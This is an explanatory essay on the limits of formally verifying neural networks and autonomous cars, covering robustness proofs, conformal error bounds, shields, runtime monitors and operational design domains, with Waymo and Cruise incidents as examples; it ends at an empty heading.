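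Memory is one of the remaining obstacles. A single layer with 262,144 neurons and 4,096 inputs needs about 4 gigabytes for its weights alone, and Vorobyov and Ilyushin measured a peak of almost 27 gigabytes when they computed bounds for a network containing such a layer. Splitting the work between two graphics processors halved the peak on each. This helps with the size of a network but not with the number of cases. They found that most of the memory during branch and bound went to the adjustable slopes that the verifier stores for every neuron, not to the weights.

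Several teams applied these methods to language models in 2026. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) tests whether GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, keeps predicting the same next word or part of a word when the numbers that represent its input text change very slightly. The method certified 40 per cent of 50 samples for changes of up to 0.002. An earlier setting, which multiplied the calculated error margin by 1.5, had certified 54 per cent, but some of those certificates were false. Doubling the margin instead removed every false certificate that the tests could detect. This is encouraging, but a margin chosen because no test contradicted it gives weaker assurance than a proof.

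In *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ladner and Althoff (2026) study the simplified networks that researchers use to interpret language models. For GPT-2 and several more recent open models, they computed bounds on how far each simplified network can differ from the part of the model it stands in for. The bounds cover one layer at a time. To chain them, a verifier would have to carry the original region through every earlier layer, which current verifiers can't do for the full model. Ladner and Althoff therefore build a new region at each layer from values they observed there. The NeuralSAT team has also proposed ZonoGPT, a method aimed at large GPT models.

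So far these attempts have not produced a guarantee that a whole language model gives the right answer, even for one question. The main obstacle may be the models themselves rather than the speed of verification. Ladner and Althoff found that GPT-2 changed its prediction for 21 per cent of sentences when they replaced a single word with a synonym. Even a perfect verifier would only show that the model isn't robust to such changes.

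### Nobody can define a pedestrian in pixels

Even if verifiers became fast enough for any network, an engineer who wanted to prove that a car's camera system detects pedestrians would still have to specify the region of inputs, which is the set of all images that contain a pedestrian. For ACAS Xu, "near and approaching from the left" translates into ranges for five numbers. An input image for VGGNet16 consists of 150,528 numbers, and no set of ranges for them defines "pedestrian", because a pedestrian may be anywhere in the picture, at any size, in any clothes and half hidden behind a van. An engineer who could define the set exactly could use that definition to detect pedestrians, without training a network.

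Researchers use local robustness instead. Katz and colleagues define a network as locally robust at an input x, for a distance δ, if it gives the same label to x and to every input whose values are all within δ of those of x. This doesn't require a definition of a pedestrian, because a person has already labelled x.

Robustness leaves out most of what "detects pedestrians" means. A network that answers "no pedestrian" to every picture is perfectly robust. Certified accuracy rules this out by counting only correct labels, but each proof still covers only pictures very close to one test picture. The traffic-sign problems in the competition, for example, use three pictures for each network. In a photograph of the same street taken an hour later, thousands of colour values will differ by far more than 8, so the photograph lies outside the region the proof covers.

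Enlarging the region makes the proof much slower. For one ACAS Xu input, Reluplex took six seconds to prove robustness for δ = 0.01 and about four hours for δ = 0.1. A very large region also includes pictures whose correct label is different, so the property is false for any good network. Katz and colleagues also tried a global version, which requires similar outputs for any two inputs that are close together. They could prove it only for small networks, and similar outputs are not necessarily correct.

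Some researchers replace pixel changes with physical ones. In MetaRoom, a competition benchmark, the task is to determine whether a network still recognises an object in a room when the camera moves. The movements are as small as a hundredth of a millimetre, a distance that a car at 20 metres per second covers in half a millionth of a second.

Other specifications go further and describe the scene itself. A generator network takes a vehicle's distance and four numbers that vary the surroundings, and produces a camera image. A second network estimates the distance from that image. A verifier treats the two as a single network with five inputs and tries to prove that the estimate is close to the input distance. An engineer can write this specification, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce. It does not cover a lorry with a ladder hanging off the back, for example,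 if the generator has never learned to generate one. The generator is part of the environment model, and nobody has proved that it represents real road scenes accurately.

### What such proofs are good for

Defenders of this work can point out that perception is only one use of neural networks. When the inputs are physical quantities, engineers can often specify how the network should behave. Collins Aerospace, an aircraft supplier, contributed networks that estimate how much longer a mechanical part will last. The properties include rules such as "if the readings are in this range, the estimate must be in that one". The company contributed them because certification authorities want evidence that a network in an aircraft has no unintended behaviour.

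The 2026 competition also included 50 problems about adaptive cruise control. Proofs for controller problems like these are stronger still, because they cover every state within fixed limits instead of only inputs close to a few examples. The property to be proved is an invariant of the same kind as in the proofs for cruise control. A car maker could use a learned component for a function such as adaptive cruise control and still have a proof, as long as the sensors supply correct numbers.

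The best defence of proving local robustness in perception networks is that this robustness is necessary, even though it isn't sufficient. If a network detects a pedestrian in one picture but misses her when every colour value changes by 1 part in 255, it is faulty under any definition of a pedestrian, so developers can fix the fault without first settling the definition. The counterexample also gives them a specific failing input they can use in retraining. When a search finds no counterexample, a proof rules out the possibility that the search missed one, which matters most if someone might tamper with the input.

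This reply justifies the research, but a robustness proof is weak evidence that a car is safe. Sensor noise and deliberate tampering are real hazards, but a proof about small pixel changes would not have prevented the rule conflict or the remote assistant's wrong answer in Waymo's school-bus cases. To make any claim about pedestrians in general, developers need statistics, which can estimate how often a detector misses a pedestrian but can't show that it never will.

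## Guarantees for cars that see and plan with learned components

Driving systems came to depend on learning because engineers can't define a pedestrian in pixels, and so can't write rules for finding one. Fremont, Sangiovanni-Vincentelli and Seshia note in *Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2021) that a single camera can produce inputs with millions of dimensions. A hand-written rule such as "a tall, narrow shape that moves at walking pace" misses a wheelchair user and a child on a scooter, and each correction creates new exceptions. A neural network instead learns the distinctions from labelled examples.

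Hand-written rules also fall short when predicting what people will do. The rule "a pedestrian keeps walking at the same speed" is right most of the time but fails when the pedestrian hesitates at the kerb. A programmer who adds a rule for hesitation soon needs another for people looking at their phones. By 2021, according to Fremont and colleagues, networks had become fairly effective at both recognising objects and predicting behaviour, but verification methods did not scale to systems with complex learned perception. They recommended splitting the system into parts and guaranteeing each part separately. How far that is possible depends on how the developer builds the system.

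### Three designs

In the traditional design, separate modules handle perception, prediction and planning, and engineers can inspect what passes between them. Waymo has kept part of this structure. In December 2025 it described one large model whose parts are trained together but which still outputs explicit objects, a description of the road, and signals for checking the planned path. An engineer can therefore state a condition on perception's output, such as "every reported distance is within 2 metres of the true one", and try to prove that the car will brake in time if the condition holds. Whether perception meets the condition remains open. The parts also exchange learned features, lists of numbers with no fixed meaning, which a condition on the explicit objects does not cover.

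Tesla uses one end-to-end network, which turns camera images and other sensor data directly into steering and acceleration. Ashok Elluswamy, who leads its AI software, argued in October 2025 that the boundaries between perception, prediction and planning are hard to define. He also thinks programmers can't write down every trade-off, such as whether to drive through a large puddle or briefly use the oncoming lane. The difficulty of ranking traffic rules supports his second point. But it is very hard to prove anything about this design, because a specification would have to state which commands are acceptable for every possible set of images. The network can also output intermediate results, such as a map of the occupied space around the car, but nothing guarantees that its commands agree with them.

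Aurora, which develops driverless lorries, combines a learned planner with a rule-based checker. Learned models propose and rank manoeuvres, and the checker rejects any that break hand-written rules (which Aurora calls invariants), such as stopping at a red light. Mobileye uses RSS as a checker in a similar way. As in the simplex architecture, only the checker then needs a proof. But the checker relies on perception to detect lights and vehicles, so the red-light rule has no effect if the cameras miss the light.

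A proof about Waymo's or Aurora's design therefore needs a guarantee about perception. Tesla's design has no separate perception stage that such a guarantee could cover, unless engineers add a checker that does its own perception of the road.

### Proving the rest from an error bound

Nenchev and colleagues used a contract to separate cruise control from lane keeping. A contract can also separate perception from the rest of the system by setting a fixed limit on the error in the reported distance. Engineers then prove that the rest of the system, which is mostly ordinary code and physics, keeps the car safe for every error within that limit.

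*ScenicProver* (Vin, Horowitz and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that combines such contracts and records the evidence for each. Its main example is an emergency braking system that must never let the car get too close to the one in front. The system has three distance sensors. The manufacturers guarantee the radar's accuracy if the car in front is wide enough, and the laser's accuracy if there is no rain or snow. The third sensor, a camera with a learned component, has no guarantee. The system uses the median, or middle value, of the three readings.

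Suppose the true distance is 40 metres, the radar reads 39.5 and the laser 40.6. If the camera reads 5 metres, the median is 39.5, and if it reads 90, the median is 40.6. Two accurate sensors keep the median accurate whatever the third one reads, so this part of the proof needs no assumption about the learned component.

The argument covers the 35 per cent of simulated conditions in which both manufacturers' guarantees apply. For the other 65 per cent, the tool runs simulations and calculates a lower bound on how often the system works. The team also proved that the control code brakes fully whenever the measured distance is too short. They assumed that full braking slows the car as specified in at least 99 per cent of cases.

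The tool combines these results by adding the maximum failure rates. If perception fails in at most 4 per cent of cases and the brakes in at most 1 per cent, the whole system fails in at most 5 per cent. This is true even if the same rain causes both failures, because failures that coincide only lower the total.

After eight hours of simulation, Vin and colleagues could guarantee with 99.8 per cent confidence that the system keeps its distance in at least 94.59 per cent of cases. The same amount of testing without the manufacturers' guarantees gave 91.55 per cent, which the combined method exceeded within 15 minutes. The combined method also saves work when software changes. If a developer retrains the camera's network, for example, the tests need repeating but the proofs remain valid.

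The proofs may become quicker to write. The team wrote the braking system's proofs by hand in the proof assistant Lean, which took significant time. For a second example of similar complexity, a drone that flies along a wall, Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code wrote the proofs in a few minutes. Lean checks every proof, so it would reject any invalid one that Claude Code wrote.

A bound of 94.59 per cent still allows a failure in about one case in 18, which would be unacceptable for real brakes. The true failure rate may be much lower, and more testing would improve the bound, but the assumption about braking by itself limits the bound to 99 per cent. The example contains no neural network. Its "camera" takes the true distance from the simulator and adds a small random error. The example therefore shows how to use a guarantee about perception but does not show how to get one.

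### A contract with real networks

In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) used actual vision networks, though in a simulated world. Their perception contract lists the readings that the networks may produce for each true state of the car and its surroundings. The list must include every reading that the networks really produce, and the controller must keep the car safe for every reading on the list. The second requirement can be proved mathematically, but the first can only be supported with data.

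On the road, the car has only the networks' reading, not the true state, so the team applies the contract in reverse. If the networks report a distance of 30 metres and the contract allows errors of up to 5, the true distance is between 25 and 35. The car acts as if it were 25, the riskiest distance in that range. This works because braking that is hard enough at 25 metres is also hard enough at 35. In practice, another network, trained on about 5,000 pairs of readings and true states, estimates the range of possible states.

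The test system was adaptive cruise control with lane keeping. One network, YOLOv8, located the vehicle ahead, and another, LaneNet, located the lane. The 54 scenarios combined three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them when the simulator supplied the true distances, but when it relied on the networks, it crashed or left its lane in all but the nine scenarios with clear weather. The correction made the car safe in 33 of the 45 failed scenarios, and the corrected trips were only 2.8 per cent longer on average.

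| Steering method | Unsafe scenarios | Rescued |
|---|---|---|
| Pure Pursuit | 15 | 6 |
| Stanley | 15 | 12 |
| Kinematic | 15 | 15 |

Miao and colleagues traced the other 12 failures to the contract. In each one, the true state at some point fell outside the estimated range, so the safety theorem no longer applied. On data the estimating network had not seen in training, the range contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time, so the contract was false for about one reading in 11. The breakdown by steering method suggests that perception doesn't fully explain the failures, since all three methods were used with the same networks on the same roads and in the same weather.

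An error bound also can't describe every failure of perception. In one of the foggy scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead, so it reported no distance that could be checked for error. Besides a contract that limits errors in distance, we also need one that limits how often the system misses a vehicle.

### Setting the bound from data

Engineers can calculate an error bound from recorded errors instead of assuming one. Conformal prediction is a statistical method for doing this, and it requires no knowledge of how the network works. Suppose a developer records 999 errors in estimated distance by comparing a network's output with accurate measurements. These are the calibration errors. For a miss rate of 1 per cent, the developer sorts them from smallest to largest and uses the 990th as the bound. In general, with n errors and a miss rate of α, the bound is the error at position

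(n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up

which here is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

If the next error arises under the same conditions as the 999 calibration errors, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 1,000. It exceeds the 990th calibration error only if it is one of the ten largest, which has a probability of 10 in 1,000.

"The same conditions" means that the old and new errors are exchangeable, which is to say that shuffling them would not change how probable the sequence is. The method assumes nothing else about the errors, so, unlike proofs about the network itself, it works equally well for networks of any size.

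A miss rate of 1 per cent requires at least 99 calibration errors, and a rate of one in a million requires at least 999,999. The rate is also an average over all conditions. If a tenth of the frames show night driving, the bound could hold in every daytime frame and fail in one in ten night frames, and the overall miss rate would still be 1 per cent.

At ten frames a second, an hour's drive has 36,000 frames, so a miss rate of 1 per cent allows 360 breaches, or one every ten seconds on average. Many breaches would be small, and a planner that compares several frames can ignore a brief one. But successive errors often have the same cause, so all 360 could occur in a single stretch of 36 seconds in which the car misjudges the same lorry.

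To guarantee a whole hour with a miss rate of 1 per cent, an engineer can divide that rate among the hour's frames. Each frame then gets a rate of one in 3.6 million, and the calculation needs about 3.6 million recorded hours. The engineer can instead record only the largest error in each hour and treat it as one example. This needs just 99 hours, but the bound is then the largest error in all 99, and the car has to allow for an error of that size at every moment.

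### Bounds that depend on where the car is

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) make such bounds less conservative by dividing the possible states into regions, such as a straight stretch and a corner, because perception is harder in some places than in others. For each region, they record the largest error there in each calibration run and use the conformal rule to set a bound from these errors. The regions' miss rates add up to the rate for the whole run, which is 5 per cent in their tests. Reachability analysis then computes everywhere the car could go if its errors stay within the bounds.

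They tried this on two small systems. The first, Mountain Car, is a standard exercise in which an underpowered car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimates the car's position from pictures. The second is a one-tenth-scale racing car that takes a single corner. A network and a filter estimate its position relative to the intended path from 21 laser distance readings. They recorded 4,000 runs of each system and used half to set the bounds and half to test them. The table compares bounds that vary with position to those of the existing approach, which vary with time.

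| System | Bounds vary with | Result of the analysis | Test runs within the bounds | Computing time (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | position | possible positions have a total width of 4.36 | 95.2% | 256 |
| Mountain Car | time | possible positions have a total width of 5.51 | 94.2% | 48 |
| Racing car | position | stays at least 20.95 cm from the walls | 97.5% | 213 |
| Racing car | time | stays at least 19.99 cm from the walls | 94.7% | 198 |

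The range of possible positions shrank by about a fifth for Mountain Car, but the guaranteed clearance for the racing car grew by only about a centimetre. The racing car analysis took almost nine days to cover 50 steps, or five seconds of driving. Branching took up much of this time, because the controller always steers fully left or fully right. Whenever perception leaves the direction in doubt, the analysis has to follow both possibilities, and each can branch again.

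Geng and colleagues reduce the computing time by merging branches that lead to similar positions. When they cut the maximum from 500 branches to 50, the time fell from 336 hours to 74, while the guaranteed clearance fell only from 20.95 to 19.92 centimetres. Developers would do this analysis before release, so the delay is tolerable for one corner. But the racing car was alone on its track, and a city has thousands of corners with other people in them.

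### Shields

An error bound helps only if the car acts on it. A shield removes unsafe actions from a controller's options. Ordinary shields assume that the system knows its true state. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption for an aircraft that has to follow a taxiway's centre line.

The aircraft has 15 possible states, each pairing one of five positions across the taxiway with one of three headings. Conformal prediction turns the network's single estimate into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The shield allows an action only if it is safe enough in every state of the set.

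For example, suppose the set contains "on the centre line" and "slightly left of it", and all three actions (left, right and straight on) are safe from the line but steering left is unsafe from the left side. The shield then allows steering right or going straight. If the set contains both "far left" and "far right", steering left and going straight are unsafe from the far left, and steering right and going straight are unsafe from the far right, so the shield allows no action and the aircraft is stuck.

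Scarbro and colleagues collected 5,500 pictures from a small simulated robot that stood in for the aircraft, and set aside 15 per cent of them for calibration. They calculated the probability of each outcome for runs of up to 30 steps. Their shield generally made the aircraft less likely to leave the taxiway or turn too far than a shield that relies on the network's best guess. At the 95 per cent setting, the aircraft also completed the run more often. At 99 and 99.5 per cent, the sets grew larger and the aircraft got stuck so often that it completed fewer runs.

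These calculations assume that the network's errors depend only on the aircraft's current state, with a fresh error drawn at each step. When low sun shines into the camera, the network is likely to repeat the same error several times in a row, which gives the aircraft more time to drift off course.

The team's theorem about whole runs is also weaker than it first appears. It applies only to perfect perception and to runs in which the system never gets stuck. If λ is the risk that the shield accepts for each action, the probability of failure within n steps is at most

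1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ

The strictest setting the team tried was λ = 0.1. Over 30 steps, this gives a limit of 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent, which rules out almost nothing. To lower the limit to 1 per cent, the shield could accept a risk of only about 0.0003 per action, which would presumably leave the aircraft stuck more often. No theorem about whole runs exists yet for learned perception, and the team leaves that to future work.

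A driverless taxi that stops may get stuck halfway across a junction, whereas an aircraft on an empty taxiway can stop and call for help. A developer who makes the bounds more cautious to avoid one kind of crash therefore also has to count the extra stops this causes.

### Monitors that share the error

A runtime monitor checks that the assumptions behind a proof still hold while the car is driving, and triggers a safe response if they don't. Fremont and colleagues list two such responses: manoeuvring the car into a low-risk position and asking a human for help. They also describe a way to generate monitors automatically, in which a program uses the car's design and models of its sensors to work out a condition on the sensor readings under which the car is safe. The hard part is modelling the sensors well and avoiding false alarms.

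A monitor can detect only what its own sensors pick up. If a camera network misses a pedestrian and the planner chooses a path through her, a checker that uses the network's list of objects will find the path clear and approve it. The shield for the taxiing aircraft has the same weakness because it relies on the same network as the controller, although the set of possible states gives it some protection.

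The usual reply is redundancy. A monitor with its own radar may detect a pedestrian that the camera missed. If two systems each miss one pedestrian in 10,000 and their errors are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. This is why Mobileye wants independent sensing systems.

The calculation assumes that the two systems fail independently. If heavy spray hides one pedestrian in 100,000 from both systems, they will both miss at least that many, which is a thousand times more than the calculation predicts. Using different kinds of sensor helps because they tend to fail for different reasons. But confirming a joint failure rate of one in 100 million takes an enormous amount of data, and multiplying the two systems' measured failure rates instead assumes the independence that still has to be shown.

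In the braking simulation by Vin and colleagues, a failing radar overestimates the distance and a failing laser underestimates it. If both fail at once, the median is the camera's reading, which in the simulation is always close to the true distance. In real snow, the camera would probably struggle as well. If two of the three sensors then wrongly reported a clear road, the median would be wrong and the system could not detect the error.

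Wider safety margins are another option, and they made trips only slightly longer in the cruise-control study. Like the RSS distances, they don't help with an object the car hasn't detected. A cautious driver can slow down in poor visibility whether or not anything is ahead, and an automated car can do the same if it detects that its sensors are working badly.

### When the road stops resembling the data

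The counting argument behind conformal prediction requires the next error to come from the same conditions as the calibration errors. Some edge cases can violate this requirement, while others are merely rare. If an overturned lorry appears in one frame out of 100,000, a network could misjudge every overturned lorry with almost no change in its miss rate. The 1 per cent guarantee would still hold, even though the network failed in the frames where accuracy matters most.

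Other edge cases are new, such as a type of vehicle that came on the market after the developer collected the data. The guarantee doesn't apply to these, and a car can't detect them directly from its error bound. Bounds that depend on the car's position solve neither problem, because they can be wider at a difficult corner only if the calibration runs included that corner and the difficulties that occur there.

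The safety system can also change the conditions. In the taxiing study, the calibration data should come from an aircraft that already has the shield, because the shield affects where the aircraft goes and therefore what its camera records. But building the shield requires calibration data. Scarbro and colleagues suggest starting with data from random actions, building a shield, collecting new data with it, and repeating. They have not yet investigated whether this process leads to a valid guarantee. Software updates raise the same problem for cars. An update that makes a car pass cyclists more closely changes its cameras' view of them, even if the perception network stays the same.

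Defenders can point out that only the calibration data has to match the road, not the training data. In Mountain Car, Geng and colleagues took a network trained on sharp pictures and gave it blurred ones. Its errors became much larger in some positions, but the bounds still held for about 95 per cent of the test runs because the calibration runs had the same blur. A developer who enters a foggier city can therefore keep the old network and recalibrate it, though the bounds will be wider and the car will have to drive more cautiously.

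Developers can also deliberately search for gaps in the data. Fremont and colleagues searched through simulated conditions and found that TaxiNet, another network for taxiing aircraft, performed poorly at certain times of day. They retrained it on a data set of the same size that covered the day more evenly, and the fault disappeared. The search could find this gap because the researchers had chosen to vary the time of day.

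In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (2025), Peper, Miao and colleagues propose a way to measure how far a guarantee still applies in a new environment. They use data from the original environment to calculate a range for how often the network makes each kind of error in each state. A model checker then calculates the highest probability of an unsafe run for any error rates within these ranges. Finally, they collect data in the new environment and calculate the probability that its error rates fall within the same ranges.

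For example, suppose the original range for one kind of error is 5 to 12 per cent. If the network makes this error in 9 of 100 pictures from the new environment, the probability that its true rate is within the range is about three in four, assuming every rate was equally likely beforehand. If it makes the error in 25 of them, the probability is practically zero, so the old guarantee is of no use in the new environment.

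The result is a two-layer guarantee, such as "with 90 per cent confidence that the model fits this place, at least 95 per cent of runs are safe". Stating the confidence in the model is more honest than leaving unstated an assumption that nothing has changed. In tests on an artificial navigation task and on Mountain Car, the method reliably distinguished familiar conditions from changed ones.

Its weak point is combining the states into one figure. The lowest confidence for any state would be the safest choice, but states with little data would lower it even where the model fits well. Peper and colleagues therefore recommend the median, but up to half of the states can fit worse than the median indicates. Edge cases are also likely to be in the states with little data.

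The method needs data from the new environment before anyone relies on the guarantee. A company can collect this data with human drivers before entering a new city, but a car that encounters something unfamiliar during a trip can't collect it in advance.

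## Operational design domains: limiting where the car may drive

Developers try to keep a driverless car in the places and conditions that their evidence covers. Driving is much less open-ended when it is limited to mapped streets in one city, below 60 km/h and never in snow. Every driverless taxi service limits its cars in this way. The stated limits make up the operational design domain (ODD), which is a taxi company's closest equivalent to the closed track of line 14.

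### What goes into an ODD

SAE's standard J3016 defines an operational design domain (ODD) as the operating conditions under which a driving automation system, or one of its features, is "specifically designed to function". These conditions include restrictions on place, time of day and surroundings, and can require certain traffic or roadway characteristics to be present or absent.

ASAM, an association of car makers and their suppliers, has drafted OpenODD, a format for ODDs that software can read. ASAM warns against confusing the ODD with the real world, which it calls the operational domain. If snow starts to fall on a car designed for clear roads, the ODD stays the same, but the car is now outside it.

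The international standard ISO 34503 sorts the attributes of an ODD into three classes, which it takes from a British taxonomy, PAS 1883:

- scenery, such as zones, road types, junctions, tunnels and temporary road works
- environmental conditions, which cover weather, smoke and dust, light, and data connections
- dynamic elements, meaning the other traffic and the car's own speed.

Here is a short ODD for an imaginary robotaxi, with the means the car has of checking each condition.

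| Class | Condition | How the car can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Scenery | mapped streets with a speed limit of 60 km/h or less | position and map |
| Scenery | no road works that close the car's lane | list of planned works, cameras |
| Environment | rain of at most 10 millimetres an hour | rain sensor, weather service |
| Environment | visibility of at least 150 metres | cameras, laser |
| Environment | no snow, and no water deeper than 5 centimetres | cameras for snow; nothing measures the depth of water directly |
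| Environment | working data connection | modem |
| Dynamic | cars, lorries, cyclists and pedestrians may be present | no check needed |
| Dynamic | own speed of at most 60 km/h, or 40 in rain | speedometer, rain sensor |

The rows, joined by "and", form a formula that is true or false at every moment. ASAM wants each boundary to be sharp so that a car can detect exactly when to start its fallback.

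The table doesn't include horses. Under a restrictive reading, anything the ODD leaves out is forbidden, so a horse in the road puts the car outside its ODD, whereas a permissive reading allows anything not explicitly excluded. The restrictive reading adds safety only if the car recognises the horse. ASAM accepts that no list of attributes can be exhaustive and settles for relative completeness, which means the ODD classifies every attribute on an agreed list as inside or outside its boundary. An ODD can therefore meet this standard of completeness and still omit something that matters on a particular street.

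In Wing's notation, E, M ⊨ P, an ODD supplies part of E, the environment. It can't supply all of E, because a condition such as "pedestrians may be present" doesn't specify how fast they may step off the kerb. ASAM leaves road users' behaviour to scenarios, which combine part of an ODD with a description of behaviour. Assumptions such as those of RSS have to supply the rest of E.

### Motorway lane keeping and city robotaxis

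UN Regulation 157, which took effect in January 2021, sets the conditions for approving automated lane keeping systems. These are Level 3 systems for motorways, so a driver must stay ready to take over. The regulation first capped their speed at 60 km/h, so they were useful mainly in traffic jams. An amendment raised the cap to 130 km/h from January 2023 and allowed lane changes.

A robotaxi's ODD is far wider. California's first permit for Waymo to test without a safety driver already covered day and night driving on city streets, rural roads and highways with 65 mph limits, and Waymo's cars could drive in fog, according to Automotive Fleet's *California Approves Waymo's Autonomous Vehicle Testing* (2018). By November 2026 Waymo served 15 metropolitan areas and had offered freeway rides in five of them, as Potter (2026) reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series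 Of Incidents*. Snow was still largely outside the ODD. Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) notes that Waymo had opened in Denver in September but was still testing its cars in winter conditions.

| | Lane keeping under Regulation 157 | Waymo's robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Roads | closed to pedestrians and cyclists, with a physical barrier between the two directions | city streets, and freeways until November 2026 |
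| Junctions | none that cross the car's path | all kinds |
| Other road users | motor vehicles | anyone |
| Who takes over | the driver | nobody in the car |

The barrier and the ban on pedestrians remove most of what makes driving open-ended. The remaining task is close to the lane keeping and cruise control that Nenchev and colleagues verified.

Even in this narrow ODD, the system needs a long stretch of road it can still handle after it asks the driver to take over. If the driver ignores the request, the system must stop the car, but it must normally wait at least ten seconds before it starts braking, and it should aim to brake at no more than 4 metres per second squared. At 130 km/h the car travels 361 metres in those ten seconds and another 163 while it brakes, more than half a kilometre in total. At 60 km/h the total is about 200 metres.

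A map can show the end of a motorway half a kilometre ahead. Under the regulation, this is a planned event, and the system must ask the driver to take over early enough that it can still stop before the motorway ends. Road works, sudden bad weather and a load that falls off a lorry are unplanned events, and sensors may not detect them from half a kilometre away. The system may then have to drive for several seconds in conditions it was not designed for, and brake sooner or harder if a collision is imminent.

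### From the depot to the roadside

A driverless taxi has no driver to hand over to. In outline, it deals with its ODD in five steps.

1. Before a trip, the company compares the route and the forecast with the ODD. On 23 November 2026 Waymo suspended its service in the San Francisco Bay Area at 4 a.m. because the forecast included heavy rain and flooding.
2. During the trip, the car keeps comparing its position, its sensor readings and incoming weather data with the limits.
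3. When a condition fails or is about to fail, the car has to detect the exit. Crossing the edge of the map is easy to detect. Thickening fog is harder, and it also weakens the sensors that have to detect it.
4. If the car can't continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, a stable stopped state.
5. The car contacts remote assistance. Waymo's assistants answer the car's questions while its software continues to do the driving. The car can also ask before it stops, and a quick answer may let it carry on.

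The fourth step can do harm. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Pulling over is usually better than blocking a lane, but the software had not determined that she was under the car. California's regulators revoked Cruise's permit, and the company eventually ceased operations (Cyprus Mail, *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises*, 2026).

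### The flood in San Antonio

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car in San Antonio, Texas, reached a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. Waymo told the regulator, NHTSA, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) that the car detected possibly impassable water and continued at a lower speed. The flood washed it into Salado Creek, according to Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026).

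The car had detected the water, but measuring its depth is much harder. Cameras and lasers pick up the surface, and muddy water hides the road beneath, so three centimetres of water on a flat street can look much like a metre in an underpass. A detailed map could help, because still water is level. If the map shows that the lowest point of the road is 40 centimetres below the water's edge, the water there is 40 centimetres deep. This method fails in the more dangerous floods, where the water is flowing fast, has washed the road away or has no visible edge. An ODD can easily include a rule such as "no water deeper than 5 centimetres", but the rule is hard to enforce because the car often can't measure the depth.

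On the day of the accident, Waymo introduced an interim remedy based on conditions it could check. It used weather controls and changes to the cars' maps to exclude times and places with a raised risk of flooding on faster roads. Four days later, its Safety Board decided on a recall of 3,791 vehicles. The interim remedy narrowed the ODD but postponed the harder problem of how a car should respond to water in front of it.

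NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026), a letter dated 11 May, lists the final remedy as under development and requires Waymo to describe it in an amended report. Waymo had apparently not filed that report by the end of November 2026, more than seven months after the accident.

Rain forecasts and flood maps only approximate water depth, so restrictions based on them miss some flooded streets and exclude some passable ones. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that Waymo later paused its Atlanta service after another car drove into a flooded street. The restrictions seem to have missed that flood, although the recall concerned only faster roads and the Atlanta street may not have been one.

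Cars also made the opposite error of stopping in the road. According to witnesses quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo software recall issued after vehicle swept away by Texas floodwaters*, one stopped for water on a main street in Austin in early May and blocked its lane while human drivers got through in the next one. On 18 November, several cars stopped on flooded streets in San Francisco before Waymo suspended the service at about 11 a.m. Stopping is better than driving in when nobody knows how deep the water is. Pausing the service before the storm, as Waymo did five days later, was better still because it left no cars standing in the water, although it also left a region without the service.

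### Construction zones on freeways

Road works can change even a motorway overnight. Waymo's July 2026 recall report to NHTSA describes six events in April in which its cars drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix and into planned construction zones. On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the Bay Area drove between cones marking a closed lane. Waymo took its cars off freeways the next day, began updating the software on 16 June, and started to return to freeways on 25 June.

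A ban on all freeways is easy to enforce, because the car needs only its position and a map. "Freeways without construction zones" is a far more useful ODD, but either the company has to keep an accurate list of construction zones or the car has to recognise them. Recognition was part of what had gone wrong, and a car that fails to recognise a construction zone will also fail to notice that it has left its ODD.

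Waymo improved both its cars' recognition of construction zones and its information about planned closures. Potter reports that three Waymo cars nevertheless entered an active closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco, on 5 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred the company from freeways and told KQED that the ban would last until Waymo had demonstrated effective corrective action (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, 2026).

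Waymo's quick action in May is a fair argument for ODDs. The company removed the cars from danger without first having to explain the fault, whereas repairing the software took about a month. The November closure suggests that widening an ODD again is riskier than narrowing it, because the company then relies on the repair.

### Combinations and events

An ODD reduces the number of situations a car may face, but the number is still very large. Suppose an ODD has 20 attributes and each can take four values, such as no rain, light rain, steady rain and heavy rain. That gives 4^20, or about 1.1 × 10^12, combinations. At one test a minute, trying them all would take about two million years.

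Testers can instead make sure that every pair of values from two different attributes occurs in at least one run. With 20 attributes of four values each, there are 190 pairs of attributes and 16 pairs of values for each, so the tests must cover 3,040 pairs of values. Each run covers 190 of these, one for each pair of attributes, and a known construction covers them all in 32 runs. This works well for faults that depend on one or two conditions.

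A car might lose track of its lane only when low sun, a wet road and worn markings coincide. The 32 runs include every pair of these conditions, but perhaps never all three together. There are 72,960 triples of values and each run covers 1,140, so 32 runs can cover at most half of them. Covering every triple takes at least 64 runs and in practice probably a few hundred, which are easy to run in simulation. However, the minimum quadruples with each further condition that must coincide, and each run covers only one way the traffic might behave. Developers choose scenarios within the ODD to cover more of that behaviour.

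These methods treat attributes as if each could be set separately, but real events often change many of them together. Within a minute, an earthquake might put out the traffic lights, crack the road, overload the phone network and fill the streets with people. An ODD could allow each of these conditions individually, and testing them in pairs would show little about how the car handles all of them at once. An event can also affect every car in the fleet simultaneously, and an ODD written for a single car doesn't account for this.

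### The San Francisco power cut

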